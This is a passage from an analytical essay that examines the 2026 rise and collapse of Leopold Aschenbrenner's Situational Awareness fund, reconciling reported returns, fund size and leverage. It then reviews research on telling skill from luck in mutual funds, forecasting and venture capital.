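Aschenbrenner's 24 November letter to investors reports a 65% loss after fees for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). These figures are consistent with a 439% gain before the third quarter, which would turn $100 into $539. Losing 65% of that would leave $189.

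| Date in 2026 | Value of $100 invested on 1 January | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| End of May | $370 | +270% |
| End of June | $539 | +46% |
| End of July | $178 | −67% |
| End of September | $189 | +6% |

The May value comes from a Wall Street Journal report that The Free Press quotes, and the July loss comes from the letter. The changes for June and for August to September follow from the other numbers. Accounts of the letter give no return after September.

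Investors' results depended heavily on when they started. 胡 reports a gain of 1,551% from the fund's launch to the end of June, so someone who invested at launch would still have had almost six times their money in September, while someone who joined on 1 July had lost 65%. The quarterly gains that Varun lists, followed by the 439%, would multiply money by 18.7, but money invested at launch had grown only 16.5-fold by the end of June. Unless some of these figures are before fees, the fund lost about 12% between its launch and March 2025.

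### How large the fund was

Reports of the fund's size differ by a factor of two, partly because they mix gross and net assets. Gross assets are everything a fund owns, including what it bought with borrowed money. Net assets are what would remain for investors after the fund repaid its loans. If a fund sells $15 billion of shares to repay $15 billion of loans, its gross assets fall by $15 billion, but its investors lose nothing.

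Son, citing people with knowledge of the situation, reported that the fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in July and were about $10 billion after the sale to Citadel. Fortune describes the $45 billion as capital, which would make it a net figure. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, summarising a Financial Times report, gives more than $20 billion before the crisis and more than $10 billion in November. 胡 gives a peak of about $24 billion.

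The $45 billion is probably gross. If investors had about $10 billion left after losing 67%, they had about $30 billion before and lost about $20 billion. The $30 billion also fits the reports of $20 billion to $24 billion if those date from before June, when the fund grew by 46%. The $45 billion could also be net, though this is less likely. A 67% loss would then be $30 billion and leave $15 billion, which matches the loss given by Lutz (2026) in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*.

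Varun and The Free Press report a loss of about $35 billion, which looks too high in either case because it would be 78% of $45 billion. The figure equals $45 billion minus $10 billion, so it may count shares that the fund sold to repay loans as investor losses.

Calcalist, citing Reuters, applies the 67% loss only to the fund's public shares, worth roughly $16 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the letter. If the rest of a $24 billion fund held its value, a 67% loss on $16 billion would have cost investors 45% in July. To end the quarter down 65%, they would then have had to lose more than a third of their remaining money by September, after the fund had stopped borrowing.

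The reported leverage is hard to reconcile with a loss of 67%. Stanciuc gives roughly four to one, Son up to 400%, and the Wall Street Journal, as Fortune reports it, three to four borrowed dollars for each dollar of capital. A fund that owned four times its capital in shares would have lost 120% of its capital when they fell 30%, even without the losses on its shorts. A 67% loss implies that the fund's long and short positions together came to about 2.2 times its capital on average. The four-to-one figure may describe only the public shares, or the peak, or a total that includes the face value of options.

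### Insight, stock picking or borrowing

Stanciuc thinks Aschenbrenner had a correct idea and ruined it with heavy leverage and too little diversification. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* agrees and adds that he had to sell just before the market recovered. The evidence that he borrowed too much is strong. A one-month fall in a volatile sector was enough to force the fund out of its public shares, and he has since started looking for a chief risk officer.

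The borrowing enlarged both the gains and the loss, so it is inconsistent to credit the gains to the idea and blame only the loss on the borrowing. If the fund's leverage was 2.2 throughout, its holdings would have gained between 115% and 200% in the first half of the year, depending on how often it adjusted its loans. On the same assumption, an investor who held the same positions without borrowing would have ended July up between 50% and 110%. The fund's investors were up 78%. So the borrowing may have added nothing to their return by then, while causing the fund to lose its public portfolio.

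Aaron Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, thinks the first-half gain required luck. In *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, Brown (2026) uses John Kelly's 1956 rule for the leverage that makes money grow fastest in the long run. The best leverage is the edge (the expected yearly return above cash) divided by the variance of the yearly return. Brown generously assumes an edge of 40% and a standard deviation of 50%, which gives a leverage of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. At that leverage, a fund typically grows by 17% in half a year, and a gain of 439% should happen less than once in a century.

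Brown's calculation applies to a fund that borrows the ideal amount, but Situational Awareness borrowed more. To show how much this matters, the table uses the same model to give the chance of gaining at least 439% in half a year, with leverage held constant, for an investor with Brown's 40% edge and one with a 10% edge.

| Leverage | Edge of 40% | Edge of 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.35% | 0.09% | 3.9 |
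| 2 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 9% | 4% | 2.3 |

Raising the leverage from 1.6 to 4 makes such a gain about 26 times as likely for the investor with the larger edge. At a leverage of 4, the larger edge makes it only 2.3 times as likely as the smaller one does. The 439% gain is therefore much stronger evidence of heavy borrowing than of good judgement. If one in ten such investors has the larger edge, the result raises the probability that this investor has it from 10% to between 20% and 30%. Even that edge could come entirely from the AI boom, because it is the whole portfolio's advantage over cash. In the same model, even the investor with a 40% edge loses 18% in a typical half-year at a leverage of 4.

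Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, joked to The Free Press about never going "full Kelly", which means borrowing as much as Kelly's rule allows. By Brown's figures, four-to-one leverage is well beyond that, and anyone who borrows more than twice the ideal amount can expect to lose almost everything eventually.

South Korean households made much the same bet as Aschenbrenner. Brown points out that by June they had borrowed a record $26.4 billion to buy shares, concentrated in Samsung, SK Hynix and other memory-chip makers. The country's main share index more than doubled in the year to 22 June and then lost about a third of its value. Many of these households received margin calls in the same week as Aschenbrenner. If ordinary savers could make and lose so much on the same boom, the size of his gain is little evidence of unusual insight.

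The essay sets him apart from most of them because he argued for the theme publicly before launching the fund. According to 胡, some of his former OpenAI colleagues have said that many of its ideas were already circulating in Silicon Valley. That makes the forecast less original, but he still invested in it when many people who shared his views did not. A later section scores the essay's predictions. As an investment record, the choice counts as one successful bet on a common factor.

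He may also have picked better AI shares than other people did. By early 2026 his largest visible holding was Bloom Energy, a less obvious choice than a famous chip maker. Testing this would require comparing his picks with an index of AI suppliers. The main source for his picks is the 13F, a quarterly form on which large investment managers disclose holdings to the American regulator. Fortune (2026), reporting on the fund's filings in March, noted that 13Fs leave out short positions, derivatives and foreign shares. They therefore omit SK Hynix, which trades in Seoul, and the shorts that produced some of the heaviest July losses. They also miss anything bought and sold between reporting dates. A reconstruction from 13Fs can show whether the visible American shares beat their sector, but it can't establish the fund's alpha.

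Even complete monthly accounts would leave mostly open whether the fund was skilled at selecting investments. By September 2026 it had about two and a quarter years of results. A t-statistic of 2 over that time requires an information ratio of 1.33, well over twice Priya's. Daily returns and positions would settle the narrower question of how much of the gain came from beta and leverage.

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, questions whether the good idea and the bad risk management can be separated. Knab (2026), in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*, reports his argument that conviction, which the investment industry treats as a virtue, leads investors to concentrate their money and borrow. The letter of 24 July fits this account, since Aschenbrenner recommended putting in more money six days before he had to sell. On this view, the certainty that got him into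 AI shares early also made his bets too large. One fund is not enough to establish whether this holds for investors in general, and plenty of people with strong convictions never borrow.

Damodaran also suggests that momentum may explain the fund's rise and fall better than AI does. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising for a while, sometimes followed by a sharp reversal. An investor who bought whatever had gone up most would have owned many AI suppliers in 2025 and 2026, even with no view about AI. A regression can include both an AI index and a momentum index, but it cannot precisely separate their effects when the two rise and fall together. An analyst could tell the two explanations apart only in a period when AI shares were doing well and other shares had the momentum, or the reverse.

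The fund's next results will not be much easier to interpret. Hedgeweek reports that it now manages more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including about $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to list its shares at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. If the rest were spread evenly over ten companies and every pair of holdings had a correlation of 0.5, the fund would have about 1.6 effective bets. A successful Anthropic listing could add billions to the fund's gains, but it would mostly be another win for the bet on AI that Aschenbrenner made in 2024.

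## Winners picked after the fact

Most investors and forecasters come to public notice only after a big win, which makes the win weaker evidence of skill. If 1,000 people each make five even-odds calls by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, because each has a 1 in 32 chance.

A skilled caller who is right 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting five out of five, compared with 3% for one of these guessers, so a perfect record is about 5.4 times as likely to come from the skilled caller as from the guesser. That ratio is the same whether the person was alone or in a crowd, but the prior probability that the person is skilled differs. A battery chemist whom colleagues already rated highly might start with a 30% chance of being skilled, and five hits would raise it to 70%. Someone we noticed only because of the five hits has to start with the share of skilled callers in the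 crowd. If that share is 1%, the five hits raise the person's chance of being skilled to about 5%.

The existence of a perfect record is even weaker evidence of skill. Among ten guessers, the chance that at least one gets all five right is 27%. Among 100, the chance is 96%, and among 1,000, a perfect record is practically certain.

The number of perfect records is more informative. If 100 of the 1,000 people were skilled, we would expect about 45 perfect records instead of 31. A researcher who counted 45 could conclude that some of these people probably have skill, but could not tell which ones.

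Comparing the number of perfect records with the number expected by chance works only if the researcher knows how many people tried. Suppose 1,000 people set out to make five forecasts each by tossing a coin, but 800 give up after some misses and their forecasts disappear. The researcher finds only the other 200, expects about six perfect records, counts 31, and wrongly concludes that the group is skilled.

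Real records lose failures in much the same way. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, report that between 1962 and 1983 about 15% of the American funds in their database reported returns only once a year. Those funds earned 5.29 percentage points a year less than the funds that reported monthly, so a study of monthly reporters alone would have overstated the average fund's return by 0.65 points a year. Management companies also try out new funds with their own money and typically open them to the public only if the early returns are attractive. The databases then include those early returns but omit the failed trials.

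Popular accounts of success often include no failures. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a 2018 New York Times article on the morning habits of 300 "high achievers". Without the wake-up times of people who achieved little, readers can't tell whether getting up early helps.

If 200 of the 1,000 guessers copy their answers from the same newsletter, the expected number of perfect records is still 31. But the actual number will usually be about 25, and one time in 32 it will be about 225. A researcher who assumed the guesses were independent would take those 225 as overwhelming proof of skill.

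### Comparing real funds with pure luck

Researchers have developed corrections for these problems mainly by studying mutual funds. There are thousands of these funds, and nearly all now report monthly. One correction, the bootstrap, simulates track records for managers with no skill and compares them with the real records.

For each fund, the researcher estimates alpha and subtracts it from every month's return. The resulting record has the ups and downs of the real fund but a true alpha of zero. She then draws months from this record at random, allowing repeats, to make an artificial history, and estimates alpha again, knowing that any alpha she finds is due to luck. Repeating this thousands of times for every fund shows how many impressive records luck alone would produce.

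In *Can Mutual Fund “Stars” Really Pick Stocks?*, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005; final version 2006) applied the method to American share funds from 1975 to 2002. Of the 1,788 funds with at least five years of returns, 29 had an alpha above 10% a year after costs, compared with the nine expected from luck alone. The researchers concluded that a sizeable minority of managers could pick shares well enough to more than cover their costs. But they estimated that half of the managers with an alpha above 7% a year were just lucky, and the evidence of skill was weaker after 1990.

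Fama and French reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using 3,156 funds, returns from 1984 to 2006 and 10,000 simulations. They ranked funds by the t-statistic of alpha so that short or volatile records would not dominate the top of the list. The table gives their results for a benchmark that accounts for the overall market, company size, and the difference between cheap and expensive shares.

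| Position in the ranking | t-statistic from luck alone | Actual, after costs | Actual, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

If every manager had just enough skill to earn back the fund's expenses, differences in returns after costs would come from luck alone. Real funds did worse than they would have in that case almost everywhere in the ranking, and only matched it near the very top. Before costs, the best funds did better than luck alone would produce and the worst did worse, which suggests that managers differ in skill, though only slightly. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before costs have a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year, so only about 2.3% of funds would have a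 true alpha above 2.5 points. According to Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance*, they expect a portfolio of cheap index funds to do about as well as the top 3% of active funds.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of method also affects the results for British funds. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2016), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, tested these funds with both versions of the bootstrap. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck by the Kosowski method, and all failed by the Fama–French method.

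Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the two methods on simulated funds whose skill they had set. When no fund had any skill, the Kosowski method should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so between 8.5% and 23.2% of the time, depending on which part of the ranking the test used. The method reshuffles each fund's returns separately, without reshuffling the market's returns along with them. As with the guessers who shared a newsletter, this underestimates how much results can vary by luck.

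Fama and French avoided this mistake by drawing the same months for every fund, but they included funds with as few as eight months of returns. A fund with 23 months of real returns might have only 11 in a simulation. Short histories produce extreme t-statistics, which raised the threshold that real funds had to exceed. When Harvey and Liu gave 5% of their simulated funds an excellent information ratio of 0.75, the test had at most a 15% chance of detecting that any skill existed, even though they accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm.

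They recommend drawing the same months for every fund but using only funds with at least 60 months of returns. In the same simulation, this raised the best detection rate only to 22.4%. It also brings back the problem of missing failures, since 1,163 of the 4,007 real funds had shorter records. Harvey and Liu therefore offer an alternative that keeps funds with as little as a year of returns and discards implausible t-statistics from the simulations. With these corrections, the evidence for skill in real funds falls between what the two earlier studies found.

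The fund at the top of a ranking may be lucky rather than skilled. In their simulations, the highest estimated alpha among the skilled funds averaged 11.07% a year. The highest among the funds with no skill was greater, because there were 19 times as many of them.

### Counting the lucky funds

The bootstrap studies mainly tested whether any skill exists. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) used the false discovery rate, the share of apparent discoveries that are due to luck, to estimate how common skill is.

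The method starts with each fund's p-value, the chance that a fund with a true alpha of zero would show a t-statistic at least as far from zero as that fund's. Among zero-alpha funds, every p-value is equally likely, so half the funds have p-values above 0.5. Funds with a large positive or negative alpha rarely have p-values that high. If 37.5% of all funds have p-values above 0.5, then about 75% of all funds must be zero-alpha.

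The share of funds with zero alpha can be used to estimate how many funds look skilled by luck. In an illustration by Barras and colleagues, 75% of funds have zero alpha. By luck, 5% of those, or 3.75% of all funds, will have a t-statistic above 1.65. If 5.6% of all funds exceed that threshold, two thirds of them do so by luck.

Of 2,076 American funds from 1975 to 2006, an estimated 75.4% had zero alpha after costs, 24.0% had a negative alpha and 0.6% had a positive one. The 0.6% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before expenses, 9.6% had a positive alpha, so some managers could pick stocks, but their customers did not benefit. In early 1990, 14.4% of funds had a positive alpha after costs.

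This method also has trouble detecting skill. In simulations by Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (*Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, 2019), it misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% a year as zero-alpha. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020) that the bias is considerably smaller with other reasonable settings, and that the method works much better on data up to 2018. Either way, the zero-alpha group includes some funds whose alphas are too close to zero for the method to detect. *Mutual funds conditional performance free of data snooping bias* describes a newer version that also uses each fund's characteristics, which helps it find more of the truly skilled funds in simulations.

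An earlier study by Harvey and Liu (2020) also found that current methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform, so the failure to find many skilled managers doesn't prove there are few. But these researchers at least had a nearly complete list of funds and years of monthly returns. There is no such list of people who have tried to predict the future of technology, and nobody knows how many made confident predictions about AI in 2015 and then stopped mentioning them.

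### How the best results can come from worse bettors

Jerker Denrell, who studied extreme forecasts with Christina Fang, argues that the most extreme performers may be less able on average than people who did merely well. Luck would then do more than mix some less skilled people in with the skilled ones at the top of the ranking.

This can happen when less able people take more risk. Suppose that there are 10,000 skilled bettors whose results average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Another 10,000 are unskilled, with an average of 0, but they bet more wildly and have a standard deviation of 2. If results follow a bell curve, the two groups end up like this:

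| Result | Skilled bettors | Unskilled bettors | Share who are skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 3,085 | 5,000 | 38% |
| 0 to 1 | 3,829 | 1,915 | 67% |
| 1 to 2 | 2,417 | 1,499 | 62% |
| 2 to 3 | 606 | 918 | 40% |
| Above 3 | 62 | 668 | 8.5% |

Only 0.6% of the skilled bettors score above 3, compared with 6.7% of the unskilled. An employer who hires from this top group would therefore do worse than one who hires at random. The employer would do best to hire people who score between 0 and 1, who seem quite ordinary.

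Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that self-reinforcing luck can have the same effect even when nobody chooses to take more risk. Denrell's example is a firm that has one lucky year and starts the next with an advantage. To see how this hides skill, suppose that half of all firms are skilled, and that skilled and unskilled firms are each split evenly between steady and runaway markets. In steady markets, a skilled firm has a good year 70% of the time and an unskilled firm 50%. In runaway markets, every firm has a 50% chance of a good first year, and after that a 95% chance of repeating the previous year's result.

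After ten years, 76% of firms with eight good years are skilled, but only 52% of firms with ten good years are, because a perfect run nearly always comes from a runaway market. If an investor drops every firm after its first bad year, the share of skilled firms among the survivors rises from 50% to 58% after three years and then falls. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) call this pattern a paradox of selection and show that it can occur even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

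### Forecasters who called the extremes

Denrell and Fang looked for the effect in economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the Wall Street Journal. They counted how often each economist correctly predicted an unusual result and compared this with the economist's average error over all forecasts. According to Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts (six) had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. In the laboratory experiments, too, people whose wild predictions came true were remembered for those successes but were the worst predictors on average.

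The economist Sung Won Sohn made the most accurate forecast in the last period of the data. Most others expected low inflation, but he predicted high inflation, partly because he had visited a Californian maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

These two cases are striking, but they do not establish a general rule. The finance blog Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005. Over so short a period, six correct extreme calls may have come from one or two opinions about the economy, which would make them closer to two successes than to six. The evidence from the formal model and the experiments that the effect can occur is stronger than the field evidence for how large it usually is.

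Average error is also a poor measure for some purposes. An investor who loses the stake on nine bets and makes 200 times the stake on the tenth has a very poor forecasting record but a large overall profit. Denrell replies that people who rely on someone with one such hit probably won't come out ahead, because the next bet is likely to miss. That is a good reason not to put everything into the person's next idea, but whether a small stake in each of the next 50 would be profitable depends on how often the big wins recur.

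### When the top performer is still the best choice

Denrell's result holds only if the less able people have the wider spread of outcomes. If everyone takes about the same risk, a better outcome is stronger evidence of skill. If both groups in the example have a standard deviation of 1, 82% of the people who score above 3 are skilled.

If skilled people have the wider spread of results, extreme success is even stronger evidence of skill. The earlier example of investors with Pareto-distributed wins assumed this, which is why a thousandfold return counted in the investor's favour. For technology investors, the strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on whether able or reckless people make more of the bets that can return a thousandfold. A venture firm that gives all its partners the same budget and the same kind of company to choose from can learn more about skill from its best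 partner's record than the public can from a list of billionaires.

Another way to deal with unequal risk is to measure it and adjust for it, as the fund researchers do with t-statistics. After making this adjustment, Barras and colleagues found that funds with short-run skill were concentrated at the extreme top of the ranking, where Denrell's example would suggest finding gamblers. They then built a portfolio from the top funds each year, choosing funds closer to the extreme whenever they estimated that more of the apparent winners were lucky. The portfolio had an alpha of 1.45% a year from 1980 to 2006. Raw returns aren't adjusted for risk, so an investor who used them could easily mistake heavy borrowing for talent, as with the 439% gain at Situational Awareness.

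Luck also matters less in some activities than in others. Denrell contrasts share trading with the Olympic 100 metres, where nobody reaches the final without being very fast. He puts start-ups nearer to trading and retail nearer to sprinting. Luck probably explains less of the success of a chip designer whose processors have been the fastest in the industry for five generations than that of someone who bought the designer's shares at the right moment.

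### Giving credit for a rare correct call

Denrell says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. Whether that is right depends on how many other bold predictions the person made. Alice's bold calls come true half the time, and Ben's come true one time in ten. If each makes two bold calls, Alice has a 25% chance of getting both right and Ben has a 1% chance, so two hits favour Alice by 25 to 1. But if Ben makes 30 bold calls, as in the earlier example, and Alice still makes two, he has an 82% chance of at least two hits, which favours Ben by more than 3 to 1.

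Probabilities stated in advance make the credit easier to measure. For events that happen 5% of the time, a forecaster can be compared with someone who always says 5%. If she says 40% and the event happens, her Brier score is better by 0.54. If it does not happen, her score is worse by 0.16. One hit therefore outweighs three misses, so she can be wrong quite often and still show that she knows something. A forecaster who says 100% gains 0.90 from a hit and loses almost 1.00 from a miss, so one hit does not outweigh even one miss.

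Denrell makes an exception for Nate Silver, who correctly predicted the result in all 50 states in the 2012 American presidential election. Silver's predictions were much the same as many other people's, but more precise, and Denrell considers him a good predictor.

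## Persistence in venture capital and where it comes from

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension schemes, university endowments and other large investors, buys stakes in young companies, and pays out the proceeds over about ten years. Firms that survive usually start a new fund every few years, so outsiders can check whether a firm that did well with one fund also does well with the next. Mutual fund managers who do well in one period mostly don't repeat it in the next.

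In *Private Equity Performance* (2005), Kaplan and Schoar found that venture firms' performance tends to persist from one fund to the next. They used the cash flows of 577 venture funds and 169 buyout funds, which buy established companies, usually with borrowed money. They measured performance by the public market equivalent (PME), which compares what a fund paid its investors with what the same money would have earned in the S&P 500 share index. A PME of 1 means the fund matched the index. When a venture firm's fund had a PME 0.10 higher than that of other funds, the firm's next fund had a PME 0.069 higher on average. For buyout firms, the figure was only 0.017.

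On these numbers, a venture firm keeps 69% of its lead from one fund to the next, while a baseball hitter keeps about 44% of his lead in batting average from one season to the next. It would be surprising if picking start-ups were so much more repeatable than hitting a ball. The 69% has a standard error of 21 points, so the true figure could be much lower. A bigger problem is that a firm's successive funds are not independent tests of its skill.

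### Two funds in the same boom

Suppose a firm raises one fund in 1994 and another in 1997, and both buy internet companies. By 1999 the internet boom has made both look brilliant. The firm's next fund, raised in 2005, gets nothing from that boom. A researcher who compares each fund with the one before it will count the boom as two good results and conclude that the firm's performance persists.

Korteweg and Sørensen call this spurious persistence. In their data, two venture funds run by the same firm overlapped for 5.8 years on average. To remove the effect, they model the logarithm of a fund's total return over ten years as

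result = expected result + sum over ten years of (γ + η) + ε.

Here γ is the firm's lasting advantage or disadvantage, which every one of its funds earns every year. The second term, η, is a shock that hits the firm in one particular year and affects all the funds it is running at the time. The last, ε, belongs to a single fund. If two funds of the same firm have N years in common, their results have a covariance (correlation before scaling) of

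100 × variance of γ + N × variance of η.

Researchers can therefore tell the first two terms apart by comparing pairs of funds with different amounts of overlap. If funds resemble each other only when they run at the same time, the firm has no lasting advantage.

Korteweg and Sørensen applied the model to 1,924 funds that 831 firms raised between 1969 and 2001 and had since wound up. For the 842 venture funds, one version of the model gives this variance decomposition, a split of the differences in results by source:

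| Source of differences between venture funds | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between firms (γ) | 0.243 | 3.5% |
| Yearly shocks common to a firm's funds (η) | 0.675 | 9.7% |
| Everything specific to one fund (ε) | 6.015 | 86.8% |

For two venture funds from the same firm that overlap by 5.8 years, the covariance is 0.243 + 5.8 × 0.0675, or about 0.63. Overlap accounts for 62% of it. The average across all types of fund and both versions of the model is 44%, so somewhat less than half of the resemblance between a firm's successive funds is spurious. The share is probably higher in venture capital, although a version of the model that allows for the year each fund began gives a smaller overlap effect there.

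### Firms differ, but it is hard to tell which are good

The remaining resemblance still implies large differences in returns. Across all fund types, a firm at the 75th percentile of lasting quality has an expected annual return to investors, after fees, that is 7 to 8 percentage points higher than that of a firm at the 25th percentile. For venture firms alone, the gap is 6.6 points.

An investor can profit from persistent differences between venture capital firms only by identifying the better firms. Korteweg and Sørensen give an example in which 60 firms make two investments each, and half of all the investments succeed. If every firm had a 50% chance of success on each investment, about 15 firms would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. If the actual counts are 20, 20 and 20, some firms must be better than others, ignoring chance variation, which would be negligible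 with 60 million firms. But if firms' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a firm with two successes has only a 70% chance of being in the best third.

Real venture funds are much noisier than this. A firm one standard deviation better than average multiplies its funds' ten-year results by about 1.6. One standard deviation of fund-specific luck multiplies or divides the result by about 12, though a few extreme funds inflate that figure. Lasting differences between firms are about as large in buyouts as in venture capital, but fund-specific luck varies more in venture capital because one or two huge successes often decide a fund's result. The average venture fund in the sample earned 17.7% a year and the median fund 8.6%, compared with 16.9% and 14.9% for buyout funds.

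A venture firm whose first five funds put it in the top quarter has only a 37% chance of truly belonging there, compared with 25% for a firm picked at random. For a buyout firm, the chance is 47%. Korteweg and Sørensen consider 25 or more funds necessary to identify the best venture firms, but by the reliability formula, 25 funds would bring the reliability of the record to only about 0.48. Even after 50 funds, the chance that a top-quarter record belongs to a top-quarter firm would be 53%. About 95% of venture firms in the sample had run five funds or fewer. Early-stage funds, whose managers have the least to go on apart from their own judgement, had the least informative results.

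### What investors know when they have to decide

A firm normally starts raising its next fund three to five years into the current one, when many of that fund's companies have neither failed nor been sold. Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, tested whether persistence survives if investors use only the results available at that point. They used cash flows from 1,408 American venture funds and 929 buyout funds raised between 1984 and 2015. The data came from the investors' own accounting systems, which are more reliable than the database Kaplan and Schoar had to use.

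The table shows how venture firms' next funds performed, grouped by the quartile of the previous fund. If chance alone determined performance, the middle three columns would each be about 25%.

| Quartile of previous fund | Next fund in top quartile, using final results | Same, using results at fundraising | Same, funds raised after 2000 only | Average PME of next fund, raised after 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
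| Top | 45% | 33% | 30% | 1.37 |
| Second | 25% | 28% | 24% | 1.29 |
| Third | 17% | 19% | 23% | 1.19 |
| Bottom | 10% | 18% | 13% | 1.05 |

The last column also sorts by results at fundraising. Much of the apparent predictability disappears without hindsight, partly because interim results predict final ones poorly. Only 54% of the buyout funds that were in the top quartile at fundraising finished there, and the pattern for venture funds was similar. Firms also choose when to raise money, and only 11% of the venture funds with a known predecessor followed one that was in the bottom quartile at the time.

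Some persistence remained in venture capital, while buyout funds raised after 2000 had none that an investor could have used. Braun, Jenkinson and Stoff also found that persistence in 13,523 buyout deals declined substantially over time, in *How persistent is private equity performance?*. For venture firms, Harris and colleagues could also predict a fund's result from the firm's fund two before it, which shares fewer years and companies with it. The link was about two thirds as strong as for the immediately preceding fund. This is good evidence that the persistence comes partly from something lasting about venture firms, and not only from the overlap between their funds.

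A venture firm's first fund, with no record behind it, did about as well as a fund that followed a successful one. First funds raised after 2000 had an average public market equivalent (PME) of 1.45, compared with 1.37 for funds that followed a top-quartile fund, a difference that could easily be chance. Harris and colleagues point out that experienced people who left well-known firms may have started many of these first funds. If so, investors could have judged those people by their personal records.

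### How early success leads to better deals

In Korteweg and Sørensen's model, γ includes anything that makes a firm's results persist, whether a talent for spotting companies or a famous name. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, tried to find out which of these explains the persistence. They followed individual investments that American venture firms made between 1961 and 2008, and recorded whether, by 2016, each company had been sold or had held an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. About 20% of the investments led to an IPO, and 51% to either an IPO or a sale.

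Each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments predicted an IPO rate about 1.6 percentage points higher on all its later investments. People quote this result from the study as "8%" because 1.6 points is 8% of the 20% base rate. A firm with one more early IPO than its rivals would therefore have a later IPO rate of about 21.6%, compared with their 20%.

About half of that advantage came from where and when the firms invested. When Nanda and colleagues compared only investments in the same year, state, industry and stage, the advantage associated with an early IPO was 0.8 points. The effect also faded, and after roughly the 60th company a firm backed, the results of its first ten investments no longer predicted those of later ones. An average fund held about 18 companies, so the advantage lasted into a third or fourth fund, which can easily take more than a decade. Some unsuccessful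 firms dropped out, but the effect faded among the survivors too.

Early success seems to have come largely from happening to invest in segments that were doing well at the time. For each firm's first ten investments, the researchers looked up how other venture firms had done with different companies in the same segments, meaning the same combinations of year, state, industry and stage. Firms that started in segments where those other companies did well had more success later, even after they had moved on to other segments. The researchers then used only the part of a firm's early success that they could predict from the others' results. This part does not depend on the firm's choice of particular companies or the help it gave them, but it predicted later success at least as strongly as early success in general did.

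Nanda and colleagues tested whether the firms had a talent for choosing promising segments by looking at their moves into segments that were new to them. Firms that had started in hot segments did no better than others at finding the next hot segment.

Early success changed the deals firms took part in. For each additional early exit (an IPO or a sale), a firm's later investments had about 4% more co-investors and involved 5.6% more money per investor. The firm was also slightly less likely to invest in a company's first round of financing, when it is hardest to tell whether the company will succeed. Firms with more early success moved closer to the centre of the network of investors who do deals together. These differences accounted for 57% to 74% of the persistence that remained within segments.

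Nanda and colleagues favour access to deals as the explanation. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company at the market price, but the founder of a promising start-up can choose among investors. An earlier study by David Hsu found that founders accept a lower price to get a well-known investor. Other investors also invite well-known firms into later rounds. A firm that was lucky early on therefore sees better companies and pays less for them, so its results stay good even if it is no better than others at judging which companies will succeed. Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that success in venture capital is "probably 10% about picking, and 90% about sourcing the right deals" and having founders choose the firm.

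### The same songs in eight different worlds

Nobody can rerun the 1990s and give the early IPOs to different firms, but researchers have run something close to this experiment in music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website called Music Lab, where more than 14,000 people listened to songs from a list of 48 by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight, which the researchers called worlds, also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

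The eight worlds began with the same songs, no downloads, and the same kinds of listeners, but ended with different hits. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among listeners who chose without seeing download counts. It came first in one world and 40th in another. In all eight worlds, the most popular songs took a larger share of the downloads than the most popular songs did among the independent listeners. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, the gaps between hits and failures widened, and the results became even harder to predict.

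Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, meaning that an early lead makes further gains easier. Because the visitors were assigned to worlds at random, a song's quality can't explain why it did better in one world than in another. Quality still mattered, since the songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well. Songs between those extremes could have almost any level of success.

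Luck should last longer in venture capital than in song downloads to the extent that an early IPO can improve a venture firm's next ten companies, since downloads did not improve the song. But a song's download count never goes down, while a venture firm has to keep producing exits, and the advantage of its first ten investments eventually wears off.

### Is there really no skill in picking companies?

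Nanda and colleagues conclude that differences in the ability to choose and nurture particular companies play little if any role in persistence. They have strong evidence that luck can lead to lasting success, but their evidence against a role for skill is weaker because their method could easily miss a useful amount of skill.

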